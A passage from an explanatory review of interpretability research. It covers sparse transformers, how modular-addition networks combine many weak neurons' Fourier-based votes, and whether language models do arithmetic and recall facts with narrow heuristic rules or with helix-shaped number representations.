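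Drori criticizes the pruning method and leaves open whether sparse training itself works. The criticism applies less directly to the OpenAI circuits, because Drori set pruned nodes to zero instead of their average. Drori suggests that using averages might have given more faithful circuits, but that the circuit for matching a pronoun to a name might then have had about 100 nodes.

### Can people interpret single weights?

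Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied one weight at a time, without pruning. They looked at when each weight matters across all the text the model normally handles.

They first set the weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then read those passages and wrote up to 100 short Python functions, each a guess at what the passages have in common, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*". To score a function $f$, they measured the model's loss in four conditions: $L_0$ with the weight intact, $L_\varnothing$ with the weight removed everywhere, $L_f$ with the weight active only where $f$ is true, and $L_{\neg f}$ with it active only where $f$ is false. The two checks are

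$$\text{recovery}=1-\frac{L_f-L_0}{L_\varnothing-L_0},\qquad \text{inverse}=1-\frac{L_{\neg f}-L_0}{L_\varnothing-L_0}$$

A weight passes if recovery is at least 75% and inverse is at most 25%, meaning the weight has most of its effect where the description applies and little elsewhere. The description must also apply to no more than half of the text, since a description that applied everywhere would pass trivially.

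The table gives the share of sampled non-zero MLP weights that passed. For the last column, a weight had to pass reliably on average over ten samples of new text.

| Model | Text used to write the description | One sample of new text | Ten samples of new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse code model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse story model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense story model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
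| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Drori's two models give the fairest comparison because they were trained on the same stories, and the sparse model's pass rate is about six times higher. Among weights with large effects, about a quarter passed in the sparse models. Most sparse weights still failed, although the test can't detect a weight whose role depends on meaning or on distant text. The test also shows only when a weight matters, not what it does.

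Most of the successful descriptions involve a single word or its neighbours. One neuron that detects numbers has separate incoming weights for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. At this scale, the model looks like a collection of narrow rules, as the lookup account predicts. A circuit can still combine those rules in several steps.

Dense models may still have circuits despite their low rates. If features overlap, the meaningful unit is a combination of many weights, so a single weight would have no simple description even in an orderly network.

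### Does sparse training reveal circuits or create them?

Dense models may contain the same small circuits as sparse ones, hidden by superposition, or sparse training may produce circuits that a dense model would never develop. The second possibility is a real concern because sparse training strongly discourages large votes. A vote among 400 neurons, for example, needs at least 400 connections. Finding a small circuit in a sparse model shows that a small circuit is enough for the task, but dense training puts no comparable pressure on a model to use one.

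Some evidence favours the view that dense models contain hidden circuits. Dense models of similar ability make errors on the same long lists as the sparse model, which suggests that they also average over the text. However, they could be using far more components to do so.

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, show how a dense layer can obscure sparse units. They trained a small story-writing model with 8,192 neurons per layer, only eight of which can be active at a time. A median of 12 neurons was enough to reproduce a single prediction. They then trained an ordinary dense layer to imitate one of the sparse layers, and each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the sparse ones. But dense layers trained on text, rather than to copy a sparse layer, may not contain sparse units.

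Deleting unimportant weights from Zhang's image models did not reveal circuits with fewer nodes. This is evidence against the simplest version of the hidden-circuit view, in which those weights are all that hides the small circuits. Superposition could still hide them, because separating overlapping features takes more neurons, and pruning adds none.

Gao and colleagues tried to connect the two kinds of model directly with what they call bridges. They train a new sparse model alongside an existing dense one. Before each attention or MLP layer, a bridge translates the dense model's internal vector into the sparse model's terms, and a second map translates it back. Training penalizes translation errors and also tests hybrids, which start in one model and finish in the other. For hybrids that start in the dense model, the penalty is

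$$\sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(y,\;S_i(f_i(h_i))\big)$$

where $h_i$ is the dense model's vector before layer $i$, $f_i$ is the bridge, $S_i$ is the rest of the sparse model, and KL measures how far the resulting prediction is from the dense model's own prediction $y$.

They then used the sparse model to edit the dense one. In the sparse model, they picked a channel that records the type of quote and calculated how its activity would change if a double quote were replaced with a single one. They translated that change through the bridge and added it to the dense model's activity. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. A similar edit, meant to make a line beginning with "return" look like one beginning with "while", had a weaker effect. Gao and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. It consists of two edits to one four-layer dense model, using channels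 they chose by hand.

The edits show that the dense model represents the type of quote in a direction that the bridge can find, and that this direction affects the model's answer. They don't show how many components write or read the direction, because a vote among hundreds of neurons could also respond to the same edit.

Bridges could provide better evidence if researchers translated every step of a sparse circuit. For example, changing the quote detector should alter where the dense model attends, while changing the classifier should alter only what it copies. Removing the translated directions should also hurt performance on this task more than on others. If those predictions held, the two models would very likely share steps. The dense model might still use thousands of neurons to carry them out, because a bridge can turn one sparse channel into a direction spread across the whole dense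 stream.

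## How can many weak neurons vote their way to an exact answer?

Ordinary dense training lets a network spread a vote across many neurons, which sparse training discourages. A small dense network that learns clock arithmetic is an unusually clear example of such a vote, because researchers can write out what every neuron contributes.

The task, modular addition, is to add two whole numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by a fixed number $p$. On a clock with 23 hours, for example, 15 + 12 is 4. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, by He, Wang and colleagues at Yale, studies a network with one layer of 512 neurons trained on all 529 sums for $p=23$. Each neuron has a number $\theta[x]$ for every possible input and a number $\xi[j]$ for every possible answer. Given the inputs $x$ and $y$, it adds $\theta[x]$ and $\theta[y]$, applies ReLU, and multiplies the result by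 $\xi[j]$ to get its contribution to the score of answer $j$. The network sums the contributions from all the neurons and picks the answer with the highest score.

### What the neurons learn

After training, the two lists of numbers in each neuron follow waves of the same frequency:

$$\theta[x]=\alpha\cos(\omega x+\phi),\qquad \xi[j]=\beta\cos(\omega j+\psi),\qquad \omega=\frac{2\pi k}{p}$$

The frequency $k$ is the number of cycles the wave completes in one trip around the clock. For $p=23$ there are 11 frequencies, because $k$ and $23-k$ describe the same waves. The input phase $\phi$ and output phase $\psi$ set where each wave starts, and $\psi$ is always $2\phi$. The 512 neurons cover all 11 frequencies, with about 46 neurons per frequency on average. Within a frequency, the input phases are spread roughly evenly around the circle, and all the neurons have similar amplitudes.

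The algebra is easier if each neuron squares its input instead of applying ReLU. To test this substitution, He and colleagues swapped the function in the trained network without retraining it. Accuracy stayed at 100% with the square or the absolute value, but fell to about 4%, no better than guessing, when neurons cubed their input or passed it on unchanged. ReLU is half the input plus half its absolute value, and the first term cancels when the network adds up neurons with evenly spread phases. This leaves the absolute value term, which, like the square, is the same for positive and negative inputs.

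### One neuron's vote

For a squaring neuron with amplitudes of 1, the activation is

$$\big(\cos(\omega x+\phi)+\cos(\omega y+\phi)\big)^2=2\cos^2\!\Big(\tfrac{\omega(x-y)}{2}\Big)\big[1+\cos(\omega(x+y)+2\phi)\big]$$

Multiplying this by the output wave $\cos(\omega j+2\phi)$ and rewriting the product of cosines as a sum gives the neuron's contribution to answer $j$:

$$\cos^2\!\Big(\tfrac{\omega(x-y)}{2}\Big)\Big[\cos(\omega(x+y-j))+2\cos(\omega j+2\phi)+\cos(\omega(x+y+j)+4\phi)\Big]$$

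The first term in the square brackets is the useful one. It is highest when $j$ is the right answer, and it doesn't depend on the neuron's phase, because the doubled output phase cancels the $2\phi$ in the activation. The other two terms depend on the phase, and together they can be three times as large as the first.

Because a square is never negative, a single neuron favours the same answers whatever the inputs are. The inputs change only how strongly it favours them, so one neuron is a very poor guide to the correct answer.

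### Adding up the votes

If $N$ neurons share a frequency and their phases are evenly spread, the terms containing $2\phi$ and $4\phi$ cancel, and the useful terms add up to $N$ times the term from one neuron. This works for three neurons with phases 120° apart, but not for four neurons 90° apart, because quadrupling their phases makes them all equal modulo 360°.

The factor in front of the brackets remains, and it causes a problem. Multiplying it out, the total for one frequency is

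$$\frac{N}{2}\cos(\omega(x+y-j))+\frac{N}{4}\Big[\cos(\omega(2x-j))+\cos(\omega(2y-j))\Big]$$

This contains smaller waves that peak at $2x$ and $2y$, which are wrong answers unless $x=y$. The last step is to add up the frequencies. At $z=0$ all $(p-1)/2$ cosines $\cos(\omega_k z)$ equal 1, and at any other whole number on the clock they sum to $-1/2$. The final score is

$$\text{score}(j)=\frac{N}{2}\Big(-1+\frac{p}{2}[j=x+y]+\frac{p}{4}[j=2x]+\frac{p}{4}[j=2y]\Big)$$

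where each square bracket is 1 if the equation inside holds on the clock and 0 if not. A perfect detector would have a single peak, at $x+y$. This one has two more at half the height, which is why He and colleagues call it a flawed indicator. The right answer still leads by $Np/8$, so its probability approaches 100% as the number of neurons or their amplitudes grow.

### A clock with seven hours

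The sum 1 + 3 on a seven-hour clock is small enough to work through by hand. There are three frequencies, and three neurons for each make nine in all. The neurons with frequency 3 contribute as follows:

| Phase | Answer the neuron always favours | Activation for 1 + 3 | Contribution to the right answer, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 1.26 | −0.28 |
| 120° | 3 | 0.43 | −0.32 |
| 240° | 4 | 3.17 | 3.03 |

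Two of the three neurons count against the right answer, but they are only weakly active, so the weighted sum still favours it by about 2.4. He and colleagues call the scheme "majority voting", but the result depends on this sum rather than on how many neurons agree.

The totals for each frequency show how the wrong answers drop out (rounding makes some columns differ slightly from their totals):

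| Frequency | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.05 | −1.05 | −0.26 | 0.73 | 1.17 | 0.73 | −0.26 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.09 | −0.13 | −0.03 | 0.15 | −0.03 | −0.13 |
| 3 | −0.54 | −0.54 | 1.52 | −2.19 | 2.44 | −2.19 | 1.52 |
| Total | −1.50 | −1.50 | 1.13 | −1.50 | 3.75 | −1.50 | 1.13 |

Frequency 1 gives the neighbouring answers 3 and 5 fairly high scores, and frequency 3 lowers those scores. The false peaks at 2 and 6 (twice 1 and twice 3) remain. The resulting scores give the right answer a probability of 86%, and using six neurons per frequency would raise it to 99%.

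### Fewer frequencies and uneven phases

He and colleagues tested how much the network needs this variety by building networks of 128 neurons by hand, all with the same amplitudes. They first limited the number of frequencies but kept the phases evenly spread. With one frequency, the average loss was 1.64, or a typical probability of 19% for the right answer. The loss fell to 0.60 (55%) with two frequencies, 0.03 (97%) with four, and practically zero with eight or all 11.

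These figures are losses, not error rates. According to the formula, even a single frequency gives the right answer the highest score for every sum, provided the phases cancel exactly. But on a 23-hour clock, the closest wrong answer then gets 96% of the right answer's score. More frequencies widen the gap, which a trained network needs because its phases are never perfectly even.

Uneven phases can do more damage. When He and colleagues used all 11 frequencies but confined the phases to a range of 72°, the loss was 4.82, worse than the 3.14 from giving every answer the same probability. A range of 144° reduced it to 0.002. Surprisingly, 216° was better than 288°, probably because the larger unwanted term depends on twice the phase. It therefore cancels over any half circle, and 216° is closer to one half circle (180°) than 288° is to two (360°).

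### How a neuron ends up with one frequency

Before training, each neuron's weights are a random mixture of all the frequencies. The scores are so small at first that the network gives every answer a probability of about $1/p$. In that state, the gradient for one neuron hardly depends on the others, and each frequency within a neuron also grows on its own. For squaring neurons, He and colleagues derive the growth rates

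$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt}\approx 2p\,\alpha\beta\cos D,\qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt}\approx p\,\alpha^2\cos D$$

where $D=2\phi-\psi$ is the mismatch between the neuron's phases at that frequency. Training also turns the two phases towards each other until $D$ reaches zero. Larger amplitudes speed up both the growth and the turning, so a small early advantage compounds. The frequency that starts with large amplitudes and a small mismatch soon dwarfs the rest. If all the amplitudes start out equal, the one with the smallest mismatch wins.

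The neurons end up with different frequencies and phases because their random starting weights differ. Nothing in this early stage coordinates which neuron gets which frequency.

In *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested a similar simplified theory on a network with 50 neurons and $p=7$. Only about half of the neurons settled on a frequency, but the theory correctly predicted the frequency for 93% of the neurons that did. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) found the same pattern in a generalized version of the task, with one frequency per neuron and nearly equal numbers of neurons at each frequency. In *Radial Suppression Accelerates Algorithmic Generalization* (2026), a penalty on the size of the network's internal activity produced clusters of about ten neurons for each of 48 frequencies.

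Training doesn't always produce single-frequency neurons, though. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) constructs a ReLU neuron that shuts off during training and freezes with its weights spread equally over all frequencies. Once the neuron stops activating, it can't affect the vote.

Training on only some of the sums also delays the result. When He and colleagues used 75% of them, the network first memorized those sums, while its neurons still mixed several frequencies, and it failed on every sum it had not seen in either order. Weight decay, which steadily shrinks all the weights, then removed the weaker frequencies, and accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%, a delayed success that researchers call grokking.

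### Random phases are enough

Evenly spaced phases would require the neurons to be coordinated with one another. Wang, Yao and colleagues prove that random phases also work. Their ReLU network has separate weights for its two inputs, $a$ and $b$, so each neuron has two input phases, $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$, which the proof draws independently at random. The only matching it requires is within each neuron, where all three waves have the same frequency and the output phase equals $\phi_1+\phi_2$. Averaged over the random phases, a neuron's contribution to answer $c$ is

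$$\frac{4}{3\pi^2}\cos\!\Big(\frac{2\pi k(c-a-b)}{p}\Big)$$

The constant is only 0.135, while single contributions can be anywhere from −2 to 2. But the average is highest at the right answer for every frequency. As the number of neurons $D$ grows, the random parts average out, and the probability of a wrong answer on any given sum is at most

$$2p\,e^{-D\Delta^2/72},\qquad \Delta=\frac{4}{3\pi^2}\Big(1-\cos\frac{2\pi}{p}\Big)$$

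The number of neurons this bound requires is too large to be useful for real networks. For $p=23$, the bound requires about 24 million neurons to guarantee 99% accuracy, partly because it also has to cover the case in which every neuron has the same frequency, which makes neighbouring answers nearly tie.

If the neurons are spread evenly over the 11 frequencies, a rough estimate is far more favourable. On average, each neuron then adds 0.14 to the right answer's lead over any one rival, with a standard deviation of 0.71. That is a fifth of a standard deviation, almost exactly the strength of the hundred invented voters described earlier. With 512 neurons, the lead is about 4.5 standard deviations, so the network would probably get all 529 sums right.

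The neurons therefore need very little coordination, though better coordination would reduce the number required. If the phases were exactly evenly spaced, 33 squaring neurons (three for each frequency) would get every sum right. Random phases require hundreds of neurons, because the errors shrink only as fast as they do in an ordinary average.

Each neuron's output phase must match its input phases, however. If the two were unrelated, the average contribution would be zero for every answer, and adding neurons would not help. Smaller mismatches only weaken the vote. If each output phase were off by 60° in a random direction, the average signal would halve, so the network would need roughly four times as many neurons. Training has to produce this match, and Wang, Yao and colleagues observed the phases lining up as accuracy rose. A network with frozen random features could not train its input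 weights in this way.

### Clocks, pizzas and integrals

In 2023 Nanda, Chan and colleagues described the same computation without reference to votes. They analysed small transformers trained on modular addition and found that the networks represent each input as a rotation around a circle and combine the rotations with trigonometric identities. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) write the resulting score for answer $c$ as a sum of $\cos(2\pi k(a+b-c)/p)$ over the frequencies. Each cosine is the useful term in a single neuron's vote, without the factor that produces the false peaks.

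Researchers call this method the clock. Zhong and colleagues described an alternative in 2023, the "pizza" algorithm, which multiplies each cosine by $|\cos(\pi k(a-b)/p)|$. The network of He and colleagues is closer to the pizza because its formula contains the square of this factor. Using absolute values instead of squares would give the factor itself.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. He and colleagues' network uses the same weights for both inputs, which forces the inputs to share a phase. In the proof, the weights are separate and the phases are independent, so the extra factor averages out and the false peaks disappear. Sager and colleagues, whose networks also have separate input weights, found no sign of the pizza. Adding the pizza formula to the clock formula explained at most 0.12 percentage points more of the variation in scores.

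In a 2024 paper, Yip and colleagues described the neurons as computing a numerical integral. This agrees with the voting account, because a sum over evenly spread phases approximates an integral over all phases, and the unwanted terms vanish in that integral.

The clock formula describes the total, and a vote is one way for neurons to produce it. In practice, the formula matches the total only approximately. In Sager and colleagues' standard network, the formula alone got every test sum right but explained only 57% of the variation in scores. Most of the remainder differed from one training run to the next. An imperfectly balanced vote would leave errors that vary this way, but the experiment doesn't identify the source of the remainder.

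### Seven frequencies or a hundred neurons?

Sager and colleagues measured how much their networks depend on particular frequencies. They used $p=31$, which gives 15 frequencies, and trained networks with two layers of 256 neurons on 60% of the sums. They ranked the frequencies by their strength in the first layer's weights, then kept or removed some of them and tested the network on the other 40%. The table gives the standard network's accuracy. Guessing would score about 3%.

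| Number of frequencies | Keep only the strongest | Keep only random ones | Remove the strongest | Remove random ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23% | 10% | 83% | 94% |
| 4 | 57% | 21% | 44% | 83% |
| 6 | 86% | 40% | 19% | 62% |
| 8 | 97% | 58% | 6% | 44% |
| 10 | 100% | 76% | 2% | 27% |

The strongest frequencies matter most. On average, about seven of the 15 were enough to recover 95% of the full accuracy. No single frequency or pair was enough, although one frequency is enough in the idealized formula. This difference isn't surprising, because the later layer was trained on input from all the frequencies and the cancellation within each is imperfect.

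The count is much higher when the units are neurons. Based on the size of each neuron's outgoing weights, the effective number of contributors in the first layer was 154 out of 256. Removing neurons one at a time and recording the change in the right answer's score gave a lower figure, about 108. A researcher could therefore correctly describe the same network as a small circuit of about seven frequencies or as an ensemble of more than a hundred neurons.

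The contrast between 7 frequencies and 108 neurons is weaker in relative terms, because they make up 47% of the 15 frequencies and 42% of the 256 neurons. The circuit looks small in frequencies partly because there are only 15 in total.

The effective number of neurons also depends on the training method. Sager and colleagues retrained the network with one change, which gave every neuron in the first layer a gradient of the same size. The effective number, measured by outgoing weights, rose from 154 to 254, while test accuracy fell only from 99.8% to 97.6%. The retrained network still followed the clock formula but relied on more of the frequencies, and the ten strongest gave 93% accuracy.

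When the researchers repeatedly removed the neuron whose loss did the most damage, accuracy fell below 50% after 23 removals in the standard network and 61 in the equalized one. When they removed the least useful neurons first, the standard network could lose 191 of its 256 neurons, and the equalized one 160, before accuracy dropped to 90%. A search for a small circuit in the standard network could therefore stop at 65 neurons, even though more than a hundred normally contribute.

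The gap was larger in networks with 2,048 neurons per layer. Pruning to 95% accuracy left 33 to 98 neurons after standard training and 138 to 229 after equalized training. A third variant, which multiplied each neuron's output by a learned scale factor and let weight decay shrink that factor, left 14 to 22. The size of the circuit that pruning finds therefore depends partly on the training method, even when the task and the algorithm stay the same.

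## Do language models look answers up with many narrow rules?

The clock-arithmetic networks were trained on only one kind of sum. A language model learns arithmetic as a by-product of predicting text, and may do it differently. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found neurons that each respond to a limited class of arithmetic problems, such as subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180. They call the collection a "bag of heuristics", where each heuristic is a simple rule that links a pattern in the input to a set of plausible answers.

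### How the researchers found the neurons

Most of their experiments used Llama3-8B and short prompts such as "226 − 68 =". Llama3-8B treats every number below 1,000 as a single token, so it produces the whole answer in one step. They replaced the output of one attention head or layer at a time with its value from an unrelated prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how far the model's prediction moved towards the other prompt's answer.

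Just six attention heads were enough for addition, and 20 for multiplication. Three heads that matter for all four operations copy the first number, the operator and the second number to the last position. The answer appears at that position only in the second half of the model. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal vectors couldn't read it reliably before layer 16 of 32.

The researchers then tested single neurons in those later layers. They kept the 200 neurons with the largest effects in each layer, about 1.5%, and held the rest at their averages. With these 3,200 neurons, the right answer scored close to the highest of any token. The model can still get the sum wrong, though. If the right answer scores 19.2 and a wrong one scores 20, the right answer has 96% of the top score but the model picks the wrong one. The figure of 3,200 also leaves out the neurons in the earlier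 layers.

### What a neuron responds to

Nikankin and colleagues plotted each neuron's activity for pairs of numbers from 0 to 300, and many of the patterns were clear by eye. They sorted them into five types:

- One of the numbers, or the result, lies in a certain range.
- One of them leaves a certain remainder, for example 2 when divided by 5.
- One of them has a certain digit pattern, such as a 5 in the middle.
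- The two numbers are identical. In subtraction, such a neuron raises the score of 0.
- The result of a division is one of two to four unrelated numbers.

They then automated the matching. If a rule covered 1,000 sums, they took the 1,000 sums the neuron responded to most strongly and checked how many of them the rule covered. For rules about the result, they also considered how much the neuron raised the score of the right answer. An overlap of at least 60% counted as a match, and 91% of the 3,200 neurons matched at least one rule.

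These labels are loose. A neuron has many chances to match a rule, since the remainder rules alone allow 83 different remainders. One subtraction neuron is labelled "result divisible by 8", but the ten numbers it promotes most are all multiples of 16, including 96, 192 and 672.

### How four rules pick out 158

Several rules together can identify the answer to 226 − 68, though no single rule does. Suppose four rules each add one point to every answer that fits them. The range rule comes from a real neuron in Llama3-8B, and the other three are invented examples of the types above.

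| Answer | Between 150 and 180 | Middle digit is 5 | Remainder 2 when divided by 4 | Remainder 3 when divided by 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 153 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 154 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 178 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 258 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 157 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Of the numbers below 1,000, only 158 gets four points. Without the range rule, it ties with 58, 258 and seven others. With a fifth rule, "the last digit is 8", the model could lose either remainder rule and still get the answer right.

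The bag of heuristics falls between a voting ensemble and a lookup ensemble. For example, a rule that responds to results with a particular remainder when divided by 4 applies to about a quarter of all results. That is far too many for an entry in a lookup table, but fewer than for a voter, which contributes to every sum.

### Removing the rules

If the model relies on these rules, removing one should mainly reduce accuracy on the sums that match it. Nikankin and colleagues removed all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy on matching sums fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, more than on other sums. They suggest that the drop isn't larger because several rules contribute to each answer, and because some neurons don't respond to every sum they should.

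In another test, the researchers removed neurons from all the rules that match a particular sum. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 such neurons per layer reduced accuracy to nearly zero at every stage of training they checked. Removing the same number of randomly chosen heuristic neurons did much less damage. The labels therefore predict which neurons a given sum depends on.

This is good evidence about the last stage of the calculation, but weaker evidence about the rest. Many of the rules concern the result, and a neuron can't respond to "the result ends in 8" unless something earlier has worked out the last digit. Removing the neurons that promote 158 would stop the model from answering "158" even if a general algorithm had activated them.

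### What later studies found

*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) tested whether the same neurons handle arithmetic in symbols, Python code and word problems, using Llama-3-8B and two smaller models from the same family. The researchers listed the top neurons for each format and kept only those on all three lists. With lists of about 100 to 500 neurons per layer, the shared neurons were enough to bring addition and subtraction close to the full model's performance. Removing the shared neurons did far more damage than removing random ones.

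Naganna and colleagues also looked at arithmetic problems that the model got right in one format and wrong in another. Copying the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one corrected over 97% of the mistakes in addition and subtraction, and 80% to 85% in multiplication. They infer that the formats share a circuit which sometimes ends up in the wrong state. But the model had already computed the answer in the successful run, so copying the activity may simply have transferred that answer.

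The labels were less consistent across formats than the neurons. On average, only 31% of the shared neurons matched exactly the same types of rule in all three formats (54% for addition), though there was substantial partial overlap. In symbolic addition, labels about the result outnumbered labels about the two starting numbers by more than three to one. So most neurons the method finds in these layers respond to properties of the answer.

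Grouping the neurons differently makes the process look more orderly. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found separate groups for the units, tens and hundreds digits in models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 families. In one example, they replaced the activity of the "units" neurons during 347 + 231 with their activity during 261 + 512. The answer changed from 578 to 573, taking its units digit from the other sum, 773. In Llama 3 8B, such swaps produced exactly the intended answer in 51% of sums for the units digit, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. The rates in the 70-billion-parameter version were less than half as high.

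These groups are far larger than a list of 200 neurons per layer. In Llama 3 8B, about 60% of the neurons in the relevant layers belonged to one of the addition groups. Baeumel and colleagues selected neurons whose activity differs between digits, and many of those may have little effect on the answer. Their main experiments also left out sums with carries, where the digits can't be handled independently.

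Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to divide the work differently. According to Baeumel and colleagues, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports one pathway that estimates the rough size of the result and another that works out its last digit. Some features in the second pathway resemble entries in an addition table. An online review of that paper describes one that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and promotes answers ending in 5.

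Two findings from 2024 still hold. A small share of the neurons in the later layers produces most of the effect, and many of these neurons respond to recognizable patterns. But all these models date from 2024 or earlier, and current models may do addition differently.

### Adding by turning a dial

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reached a conclusion that seems to contradict the bag of heuristics. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on sums of two numbers below 100. They began with how the models represent a single number $a$, and found that nine quantities describe most of what matters:

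$$a,\quad \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\quad \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\qquad\text{for } T=2,\,5,\,10,\,100$$

The first quantity grows steadily with the number, and each pair goes around a circle. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, the shape of a coiled spring. The circle with $T=10$ gives the last digit, and the one with $T=2$ separates odd from even numbers.

To test whether GPT-J uses this helix, the researchers gave it a sum with the wrong first number and replaced its internal vector for that number with the vector for the right one. At the best layer, this raised the right answer's score by 8.34 points. Inserting only the nine-part helix raised it by 7.21 points, or 86% as much. A general-purpose summary with the same number of parts raised it by 6.13 points, and a polynomial by 3.09. A helix fitted to numbers in shuffled order didn't work.

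They propose that the model adds by rotating the circles, as in the clock algorithm for modular addition. For 26 + 37, the circle with $T=10$ turns by 216° for the 6 and 252° for the 7. The total is 468°, which is one full turn plus 108°, the position of 3. The circle with $T=100$ turns by 93.6° and 133.2°, which add up to 226.8°, the position of 63. Neighbouring numbers on this circle are only 3.6° apart, so a little noise could turn 63 into 62 or 64. The circle with $T=10$ can tell these apart by their last digits, which are 36° apart.

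In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the two helices to the last position. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 convert it into scores for possible answers. The model could still complete 80% of the sums when the researchers held all but the top 1% of neurons at their averages. It kept about three-quarters of that performance when they replaced the inputs to the top neurons with combinations of waves.

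Kantamneni and Tegmark don't know how the middle layers turn two helices into one. They suspect that the neurons use an identity such as $\cos(a+b)=\cos a\cos b-\sin a\sin b$, but couldn't isolate the calculation. Another possibility is a vote like the one in the modular addition networks. The sum's helix had a smaller effect in Llama3.1-8B. The number helix did worse than the general-purpose summary on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation.

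### Can both accounts be true?

They can, to a large extent, because a neuron that reads a wave can behave exactly like a rule. Suppose the residual stream contains a wave for the sum $s$, and a ReLU neuron computes

$$\text{ReLU}\left(\cos\frac{2\pi(s-3)}{10}-0.9\right)$$

If $s$ ends in 3, the cosine is 1 and the neuron's output is 0.1. For every other last digit, the cosine is at most 0.81 (when $s$ ends in 2 or 4) and the output is zero. The method that Nikankin and colleagues used would label this neuron "result ends in 3", which describes when it is active. The wave explains how the neuron can be active only for those results. Range rules could come from the steady quantity and the circle with $T=100$ in the same way.

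Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use waves to represent numbers, but think this is only part of the mechanism. Some of their rules, such as those for remainders after division by 7 or 8, match none of the helix's four periods. Their rules also cover all four arithmetic operations, while the case for the clock is about addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the clock may be one of several methods that a model combines.

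The contrast between rules and algorithms is less sharp than it sounds. Children learn written addition by memorizing the sums of single digits and then using a procedure for carrying. A table with 100 entries, one for each pair of last digits, is pure lookup, but it gives the last digit of the sum of any two whole numbers. Lookup limits what a model can do only if the entries are too specific to reuse.

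### Facts as keys and values

Facts are a different case, because no algorithm can derive the capital of France from the word "France". The model has to have stored it somewhere. A popular view is that it does so in the MLP (or feed-forward) layers, which would act as key-value memories, the reading of neurons behind the lookup account. Naganna and colleagues write the output of such a layer as

$$y=\sum_i \sigma(x\cdot k_i)\,v_i$$

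where $x$ is the vector that enters the layer, $\sigma$ is a non-linear function such as ReLU, and $k_i$ and $v_i$ are the key and value of neuron $i$. For example, a key might match "Eiffel Tower" and its value might raise the score of "Paris".

Whether the layer stores facts depends on what its keys and values are, because the formula is true of any such layer. According to Nikankin and colleagues, Geva and colleagues found in 2021 that keys match particular topics or short word sequences, and that values promote plausible next words. The arithmetic neurons extend this finding to keys that match patterns in numbers.

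*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* provides more recent but weak support. It found that the neurons that mattered most varied widely between examples of the same task. If models look answers up, different questions should match different keys and so use different neurons. But as with the name task, a fixed procedure could produce the same pattern.

Llama 3.1 8B probably stores more facts than it has neurons (about 459,000), so many facts would have to share neurons. This makes the simplest version of the lookup idea, with one neuron for each fact, hard to believe.

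The way the model answers the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas is further evidence that it doesn't just look facts up in a table. Arora and colleagues used a single neuron to switch the answer from the capital to the state. That neuron had the same effect for many states, so it can't hold a fact about Texas. The model may well store "Dallas is in Texas" as an entry, but it combines that entry with a step it reuses for other states.

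### Is a bag of heuristics all there is?

*The Heuristics Hypothesis*, a post on the forum LessWrong, extends the idea to everything a neural network does. It defines a heuristic as a simple, local function learned from the training data, such as "if dog ears and a dog snout are present, strengthen the dog feature". On this view, each layer contains many heuristics, and later layers use their outputs. A network generalizes when it combines heuristics in ways that never occurred in training. The post also proposes, more tentatively, that learning more heuristics and more ways to combine them is enough to reach human-level AI and beyond.

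The hypothesis suggests that interpretability research should look for functions rather than features. The post estimates that explaining a single prediction might involve between a thousand and a million heuristics, which other language models could help sort. It acknowledges that several explanations of the same prediction may be equally good.

The author says the hypothesis's main weakness is that any computation can be broken down into simple functions if there is no limit on how many, so the hypothesis is compatible with anything a network might do. It becomes testable if it also requires that people can understand the pieces and that the pieces reproduce the network's behaviour. The evidence is also biased towards simple rules, because researchers can find them more easily than complicated data structures.

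A related view is that a language model is like a giant lookup table whose entries are small circuits rather than answers. A large model has about a hundred layers, so it must finish any calculation in about a hundred stages before producing the next token. This leaves little room for searching through options or planning far ahead. But each layer is very wide, so the model could store an enormous number of shallow circuits in superposition and use whichever ones fit the input. If so, a model that fails at a problem would tend to try another stored strategy instead of working out what went wrong.

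Shallow pieces can combine to produce behaviour that isn't shallow, which weakens this argument. Logic gates are among the simplest circuits, yet people can build any computer program out of them. When a model writes out its reasoning, each new token also adds another pass through all the layers. Through attention, each pass can use the internal vectors at earlier positions as well as the words written so far.

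Storage also limits how large the table can be. The formula in *Circuits in Superposition* implies that a model with a trillion parameters could hold about 100 million circuits of 1,000 parameters each if ten are active at a time. That is far too few for every situation to have its own circuit, so the model would have to reuse and combine them.

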